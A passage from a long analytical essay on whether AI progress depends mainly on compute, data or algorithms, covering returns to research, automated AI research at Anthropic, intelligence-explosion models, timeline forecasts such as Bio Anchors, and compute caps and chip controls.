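On average, the algorithm was about 18 years old and the dataset less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that the necessary algorithms often already exist in the literature and that the field lacks good data, which would mean Matsuda was looking for the wrong thing.

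But six successes chosen in hindsight are weak evidence. Fast enough computers had also appeared only shortly before most of these results, so one could use the same comparison to argue that hardware determined their timing. Sutton credits Deep Blue's victory to deep search rather than its library of games. The ages of the algorithms are also debatable, because the winning systems used improved versions. Wissner-Gross treats GoogLeNet as a variant of a 25-year-old method, but Hernandez and Brown found that it needed less than a quarter of the compute AlexNet had two years earlier.

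He also suggested that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative works or pass standardized exams within a few years. Language models did later pass such exams. They had far more text to learn from, but also a new architecture and vastly more compute, so we can't tell from his prediction which of the three mattered most.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes a newer version of the argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He thinks "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain, and that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data separately. He says he is fairly sure of this from experience, but admits he presents no detailed evidence.

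Epoch AI finds it plausible that better training data explains much of the apparent progress in algorithms. DeepSeek released its V3 model almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million times between the two models, but their algorithms don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Over the same period, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

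*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) offers weak support. In its comparisons of older and newer models, most of the software gain came from using tokens more efficiently, and little from using parameters more efficiently. But the study can't distinguish better text from algorithms that learn more from the same text. Ho also reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split between tokens and parameters, though the estimated overall rate of progress stayed fairly stable.

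Alex Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, has objected that the team doesn't claim data accounts for whatever the MIT experiments failed to explain. The team measures progress using loss, which doesn't translate straightforwardly into performance on practical tests.

A direct test would train models with old and new methods on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations from different years, and concluded that data contributed more than recipes. The design avoids Whitfill's problem because the researchers chose the combinations themselves.

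However, the comparison begins after the invention of the transformer, so it leaves out the biggest change in architecture. It also uses relatively small training runs, where methods that mainly help large models would show little benefit. The result is therefore good evidence about recent improvements in small-scale pre-training, but weaker evidence about the whole period since 2012.

### The effect of distillation

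Distillation makes the accounting harder still, because the apparent saving disappears once researchers add the compute used to train the larger model. A company that can buy the large model's answers cheaply still saves most of the compute, so it makes sense for Scher to include distilled models in an estimate of catch-up. Ho and colleagues leave them out of their main estimate because they want to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models may remain in the data. Ho is not convinced that distillation and synthetic data explain the high estimates, because studies that try to exclude them still find rapid progress.

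When distillation contributes to catch-up, compute spent by the leading companies is counted as software progress among their followers. Rapid catch-up is then partly a result of large training runs, and it would probably slow if those runs stopped.

Separating data from algorithms also changes the comparison with compute. Nobody has reliably measured how much each contributed to software progress, but assume the split was even on a log scale. If compute grew fivefold a year and software improved tenfold, compute would account for 41% of the growth in effective compute, and data and algorithms for about 29% each. If software improved only threefold, the shares would be 59%, 20% and 20%. Compute would be the largest of the three unless software as a whole improved more than 25-fold a year. New algorithms, which Matsuda considered the missing piece, would therefore have contributed less than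 compute even if Ho's best guess is right.

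## What automated research shows about which input is scarce

If a shortage of ideas is holding back AI progress, adding many automated researchers should speed it up greatly. If the shortage is of compute to test ideas, the added researchers will mostly wait for chips. AI companies have in effect begun to test this by giving more of their research to their own models. But they have also kept buying chips and hiring people, so interpreting the results requires a model of how research works.

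### Returns to research

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Researchers make software more efficient, but each improvement usually makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of A = θ × F^λ / A^β

A is the software's efficiency, F is research effort and θ is a constant. A λ below 1 means researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

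If AI systems do all the research, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips each time efficiency doubles, so F grows in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as A^(λ−β), which rises over time if r is above 1. If λ = 1, r = 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months. At that pace the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so it must break down before then. If r = 0.5 instead, the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months, and progress keeps slowing.

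Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates were all above 1, but the ranges included values below 1. Counting papers within one field misses ideas from other fields. For example, transformers use a shortcut between layers inspired by work on computer vision.

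They also estimated r from OpenAI's own inputs. Its compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field had grown about threefold a year. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96. That may be too low, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, whose resources have probably grown more slowly than its own.

### Adding compute to the model

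Researchers need compute as well as thinking time. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ percent. When σ is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other. If both have equal weight, research effort is

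F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute and L is the number of researchers, human or artificial. Suppose both start at 1 and K stays fixed. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the formula becomes F = 2/(1 + 1/L). Ten times as many researchers then produce 2/1.1, or about 1.8, times the research effort, and adding more researchers can never more than double the original effort. If σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so ten times as many researchers produce about 3.2 times the effort.

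| Elasticity of substitution | 10× researchers | 100× researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | No limit |

The limit rises quickly as σ approaches 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), at which unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Compute would be a bottleneck, but before reaching the limit a company could still make progress in a year or two that would have taken decades at the old rate.

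In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because, if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

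When σ = 1 and compute has two thirds of the weight, Ho and Whitfill have to divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below the threshold of 1.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

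But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best models, rather than compute as such. If the largest training runs grow tenfold, an experiment at a tenth of their size needs ten times as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu found that the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. Allowing for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

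The second estimate relies on a flawed assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to estimate.

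The ratio may also be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That would make the ratio nine instead of one third. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates.

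The first estimate also depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but what matters most in the model is whether σ is above or below 1. The data therefore don't establish whether compute would stop an acceleration.

### Work that has to happen in order

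Time can also limit research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next. A company with more chips can run more AI experiments at once, but many steps within each experiment still can't start until earlier ones finish.

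Trammell proposes that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the means of dividing and coordinating their work, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. If coordination improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard model still holds. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may come later, or automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

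Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies also tend to think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

If a company runs a million agents and progress barely speeds up, the cause could therefore be poor coordination rather than a lack of compute. The test at the start of this section can't distinguish between these causes unless the company also varies its compute.

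### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated research. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where Claude does most of a task from a general instruction and a human supervises.

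The share of work led by Claude was under 1% in February, according to Mint, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. About 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. These are the company's own figures, based on internal records such as Slack messages.

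The 26% measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work goes. Suppose the tasks have to happen in order, the share is based on how long they used to take, and Claude now finishes its part instantly. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit, known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

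Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the effect requires evidence from inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, obtained such evidence in an 11-week investigation of Anthropic and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

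METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's speedup in model development. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI use in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. People still directed the work and mostly used the models as assistants. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

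This is the best evidence so far that more research labor speeds up progress even if training compute grows no faster than before. It has several weaknesses, though:

- Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company took out most of the evidence METR found most useful.
- The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement.
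- Progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later period look fast by comparison.

METR's overall range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The result doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's compute was still growing.

Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If labor and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, 12 times the labor would give 1.8 times the research effort at σ = 0.5 and 3.5 times at σ = 1.

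The measured speedup falls in this range, but we can't infer σ from it. If software accounted for half of the earlier progress and was the only part that sped up, software progress must have become about 2.8 times as fast to make the total 1.9 times as fast. The factor of 12 applies only to the latest model, whereas the speedup is an average over a year. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help.

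OpenAI has published less about its pace of progress. The company says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Indian Express. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth may have started from almost nothing, but it shows that AI researchers use the same chips as experiments, so a company that runs more AI researchers may have to run fewer experiments.

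### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Progress could become twice as fast and then stay at that speed. For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to increase research effort by enough to produce a larger improvement next time. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to check this:

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better software > 1

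They put the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last quantity because the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

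They estimate the actual gain by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the older model gave engineers no net benefit, and use Anthropic employees' report of a fourfold gain from a recent model. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. They think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, so the true figure was likely even further below the threshold. But they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

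The employee reports in METR's study raise the question of whether it already has. The 12-fold gain was about double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the reports are taken at face value and research effort doubled, that would meet the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. But compute also contributes to research effort. If labor has only a third of the weight and σ is 1, doubling labor raises effort by 26%, and the newer model's score would have to be less than about 1.5 points higher. Errors in the employees' guesses could easily change the answer.

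The speed of progress alone is also a poor indicator of a feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements can start to amplify each other before anyone notices an acceleration, and rapid progress can have other causes. Its central quantity, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, is the number of improvements of the same size that each improvement leads to in the next generation of models. The key threshold is whether this number is greater than one.

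### Labor or insight

People who think ideas are scarce can reply that current systems don't test their claim, because AI agents write code, run experiments and adjust known methods. A hundred thousand competent assistants might never find Matsuda's master algorithm or the principle of human learning that Sutskever is looking for. On this view, the speedup at Anthropic shows a shortage of labor rather than of rare insights.

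Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress from automated research could speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's compute to zero, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

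*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between making AI researchers cheaper and making them able to do more kinds of work. If every kind of research task is necessary, making them cheaper helps less and less while some tasks still require people. Progress then depends more on how quickly AI becomes able to do those tasks. The paper's model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it can't show which input would run short first.

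Evidence on whether judgment is one of those tasks is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude, in which the Mythos Preview model did better than the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. But another study found weaknesses in both judgment and execution when AI systems attempted whole research projects.

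Choosing well between options is also easier than thinking of one that nobody has considered. The ideas-first view would be much weaker if AI agents discovered something as valuable as the transformer. If they keep producing only small improvements, its supporters can argue that the rare ideas are still missing, while people who emphasize compute can argue that the agents had too few chips to recognize them. Telling these explanations apart would require giving the agents more compute.

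### Doing more with less compute

Some people expect automated researchers to get around a shortage of compute by planning experiments more carefully, finding mistakes before a run starts and stopping unpromising runs early. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient. If so, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. Research effort then doubles at any value of σ, and a σ below 1 no longer prevents an intelligence explosion.

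That argument works if researchers can test an idea on a model with a fixed level of ability, because such models keep getting cheaper to train. It fails if an experiment must use a fixed fraction of the largest training run's compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't change how many such experiments fit into a budget. If important methods prove useful mainly at large scale, the second case is more realistic.

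Researchers can still save compute by extrapolating from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. But Whitfill and Wu show that a constant saving doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion occurs in their model. To affect that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, and this improvement has a limit because an experiment that is too small contains no information about how a large model will behave.

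Even if automated researchers searched for algorithms perfectly, they could find better methods long before anyone has the chips to use them, if those methods need larger training runs to show their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more optimistic possibility. Researchers may have mostly found methods suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers might look for methods that work well at a fixed size. Past data can't show how many such methods exist, since few people had a strong reason to look for them.

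### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of existing data won't resolve these disagreements, and propose several experiments. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve software. Another is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They also want to measure how much software progress comes from better data, because they think an explosion is less likely if data accounts for most of it.

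Cunningham and colleagues suggest making a randomized experiment cheaper by using AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but a large difference between the answers for staff and compute would show which shortage they feel more strongly.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. If the experimenters also varied the compute available for test runs, they could estimate σ directly. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, multiplying either the agents or the compute by ten would raise research effort 1.8-fold, while multiplying both by ten would raise it tenfold. If σ were 2.58, multiplying either one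 alone by ten would raise it 4.6-fold. The experimenters would have to count the compute that runs the agents separately from the compute used for test runs.

Such an experiment is feasible on small models, but its results might not hold for frontier models. Ho and Whitfill note that testing whether an improvement works in a full-sized training run requires enough compute for one, which only a few companies have.

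## What each view implies for forecasts and for limits on AI

Until someone runs such experiments at the frontier, forecasters have to assume what drives progress. If it is compute, they can use spending, chips and power to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. If an idea is missing, they have much less to base an estimate on. If better methods depend on larger machines, a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress as well as growth in compute.

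Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year. Now suppose growth in training compute slows to twofold a year.

| Scenario | Compute per year | Software per year | Effective compute per year | Time to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
| Only compute slows | 2× | 3× | 6× | 3.9 years |
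| Software slows too | 2× | 1.5× | 3× | 6.3 years |

The delay is 1.3 years if software keeps its old pace and 3.7 years if it doesn't.

Slower growth in compute could also slow software progress, for two reasons. Researchers with less compute can test fewer ideas, and methods whose advantage grows with scale improve less when training runs grow more slowly. The fits by Gundlach and colleagues imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 1.7-fold a year when compute grows fivefold a year, but only about 1.26-fold when compute doubles each year. Measured software progress would therefore slow even if researchers invented as much as before.

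### What could slow the growth of compute

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once when the returns are uncertain. They are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next one, so slow construction also delays later investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
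|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035. But its essay is inconsistent, later giving a figure of eight months per tenfold increase and describing four months as plausible. Builders can also be much faster than usual, as xAI was when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

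The leading companies' computing power has so far grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, based on 2.25-fold growth in global compute and a 1.5-fold rise in the company's share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025.

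OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the chip industry. Quadrupling it each year would then require AI capital spending, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop then, because even constant spending adds chips and the chips keep improving.

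Money seems to be a less immediate limit than chips and buildings. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion that year and still couldn't meet demand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Much of the debt relies on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which profit from the equipment they help finance. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest block that Broadcom guaranteed but wanted 8.5% on a riskier block without a guarantee. If the guarantors lost confidence, financing could quickly become a constraint.

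Training text might run short as well. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that models that use only a small part of their network for each token may need 240 tokens per parameter, instead of Chinchilla's 20. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion before 2023, including low-quality text. Repeating text helps up to a point.

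Epoch AI has also published the opposite forecast in *AI 2030*, which argues that compute, investment, data and power can all keep growing at their recent rates until 2030. Earlier predictions of a slowdown are also a reason to be cautious about new ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, once concluded that AI would have to shift away from ever more compute toward more specialized methods, but training runs have kept growing rapidly.

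### Forecasts with a slowdown built in

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth would do to METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that better algorithms come only from compute spent on experiments. When compute grows steadily, this gives

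growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and r is the returns to research. Growth rates are logarithmic, so a fall from fourfold to twofold a year counts as a halving. Halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon, because algorithmic progress slows with it. In the opening example, this rule would cut software progress from 3-fold to 1.6-fold a year, close to the assumed 1.5-fold.

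The researchers applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

A test of the idea compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, but the gains seemed to level off slightly at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Two model families provide only weak evidence for either estimate.

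The model's larger weakness is its assumption that research labor doesn't limit progress, which rules out a takeoff driven by automated research. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Adding AI researchers whose numbers and skill grow rapidly could change the result much more.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, makes that addition. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and annual growth then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. People do only the research tasks that AI can't, so once AI can do 99% of research tasks, the same staff can do up to 100 times as much work. Kwa's median date for that level of automation is mid-2032. Most of the progress happens before the compute slowdown has much effect.

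Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and calls its inputs educated guesses. He also assumes that labor can partly make up for a shortage of compute (an elasticity of 1), which previous research has neither confirmed nor ruled out. The two forecasts differ mainly on this assumption rather than on how many chips the industry will make.

A more detailed model shows roughly how much these choices matter. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, changed its forecast for a superhuman programmer to a date three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes about one year of the change to slower expected growth in compute and staff, and about another to including the compute needed for experiments.

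### Cotra's forecast from the brain

The best-known attempt to use compute to forecast when advanced AI will arrive is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, usually called "Bio Anchors". Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, and when growth in spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make that much effective compute available.

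Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains that Ajeya Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses about how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. The central guesses were based on estimates of the brain's computing speed and assumed that the AI had to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years, with longer tasks needing more compute. A much higher guess was based on the computation done by all animal brains over evolution.

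The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. As a simplified example, suppose that advanced AI requires 10^12 times the effective compute of GPT-3 and that growth starts from GPT-3's level in 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, which Alexander says is roughly what Cotra expected, developers reach the requirement in about 22 years, around 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, the rate he takes from Epoch AI's later data, they reach it in less than 12 years, around 2032.

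Cotra's median forecast was around 2050. Alexander thinks her main mistake was the rate of algorithmic progress. She started from Hernandez and Brown, whose image-recognition results imply about 1.7-fold a year, and lowered this to 1.3-fold because she expected broader abilities to improve more slowly. Alexander compares her figure with a later estimate of threefold. She had warned that she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which added AI's contribution to research, gave 2043, or 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates.

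The corrected date isn't a successful prediction yet, because nobody can check the compute requirement until such an AI exists, and the threefold rate is contested. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough limits on the date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the method because he expected a new paradigm to make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such shift has happened and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before 2050 even if the existing paradigm was too slow, because researchers would then find a new one. This argument doesn't require the new paradigm to have appeared already.

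### If an idea is missing

Forecasters can't use a supply chain to estimate when someone will find a new idea. Suppose the chance of someone finding it is 5% each year, whatever happens to compute. The median wait is then about 13.5 years, with a 10% chance of waiting about two years or less and a 10% chance of waiting 45 years or more. Nobody knows the true yearly chance, and doubling it would roughly halve all these times.

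Forecasters who mostly extrapolate trends also allow for long delays. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast the full automation of coding in mid-2032, with an 80% range of 2027 to 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that general AI still wouldn't exist in 2050. Kokotajlo considers continual learning and learning from little data the most plausible gaps in current systems, but he thinks AI might automate research without either and then help find what is missing.

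If an idea comes late, computers will have improved in the meantime, creating a hardware overhang. The longer the wait, the more abrupt the change could be. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to do what a human brain does. If a new method achieved this, an exascale machine running at 35% of its peak speed could run 350 copies. At the same percentage of peak, one of today's largest data centers, with a peak of about 10^21 FLOP/s, could run 350,000.

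Kokotajlo adds that the first successful method would probably waste a lot of compute, so developers could improve it quickly on the hardware they already had. For both reasons, part of him expects a very fast takeoff if advanced AI arrives late, although in his group's model, fast takeoff tends to go with early arrival.

The jump might be smaller in practice, because a new method could run poorly on existing chips or need years of large experiments before it worked well. Training models to reason, for example, sped up progress but did not produce human-level AI overnight. A compute overhang could cause an abrupt jump only if the new method needed little further development.

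### Limits on training compute

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when a model's abilities are still hard to predict. But Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a handful of exceptional models would then cover many well behind the frontier.

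Software progress causes the opposite problem by making dangerous abilities available below the threshold. Suppose a worrying ability first appears at 10^26 FLOP. If software improves threefold a year, developers would need only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to reach it three years later. If software improves tenfold a year, they would need 10^23. The rates in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* would bring the requirement below 10^25 within one year. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover an even larger number of harmless models.

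Epoch AI points out that if software progress is very fast, then soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices could have enough compute to train similar models themselves. Rules that cover only the largest training runs would gain time for other defenses but would not prevent this.

A cap on all training runs would also become less effective as algorithms improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal that Forethought discusses, recommends a maximum of 10^24 FLOP. If software improved threefold a year, a run at the cap after four years would be equivalent to a run with 81 times as much compute at the start. The proposal therefore also recommends banning some algorithmic research, though it describes such a ban as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

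Forethought argues that a cap would work better if the largest gains depend on scale. It estimates a 13-month doubling time for training runs of constant size, which implies a gain of about 13-fold over four years instead of 81-fold. Banning research would then be less necessary.

This argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scored much higher than GPT-3 with about the same training compute. Better data may explain much of the improvement. If some of that data came from larger models, a strict compute cap would eventually limit the supply, though developers could still get data from large models that already existed.

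### Limits on research and on chips

Restricting algorithmic research while compute keeps growing looks less promising. *AI 2040*, another plan that Forethought examines, would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. If a new method is worth a factor of 2 at 10^26 FLOP, and its advantage grows with scale as quickly as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it would be worth a factor of about 190 at 10^32. Even a clumsy version would then be hard to overlook. Forethought also expects larger runs to make new kinds of improvement possible. These arguments weaken if future methods give the same advantage at every scale.

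Restricting chips is a more natural policy for someone who thinks compute drives progress. Large data centers are hard to hide, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build. If progress in methods also depends on compute, having fewer chips would slow that too, and the delay could be much longer than one would estimate from chips alone.

Someone who thinks an idea is missing would rely much less on chip controls. A small group might make the discovery using too little hardware for any control to cover, as the inventors of the transformer did. Regulators also can't track researchers' ideas the way they can count chips. Secrecy might slow the spread of a discovery, but it wouldn't stop another group from making it independently.

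Limiting training but not chip production could also add to a hardware overhang. If the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year during a five-year cap on training, developers would have about 100 times as much when the cap ended as when it began. Slowing chip production would avoid part of this buildup. It would also limit how many copies of a new system anyone could run, even if it did nothing to prevent the discovery that made the system possible.
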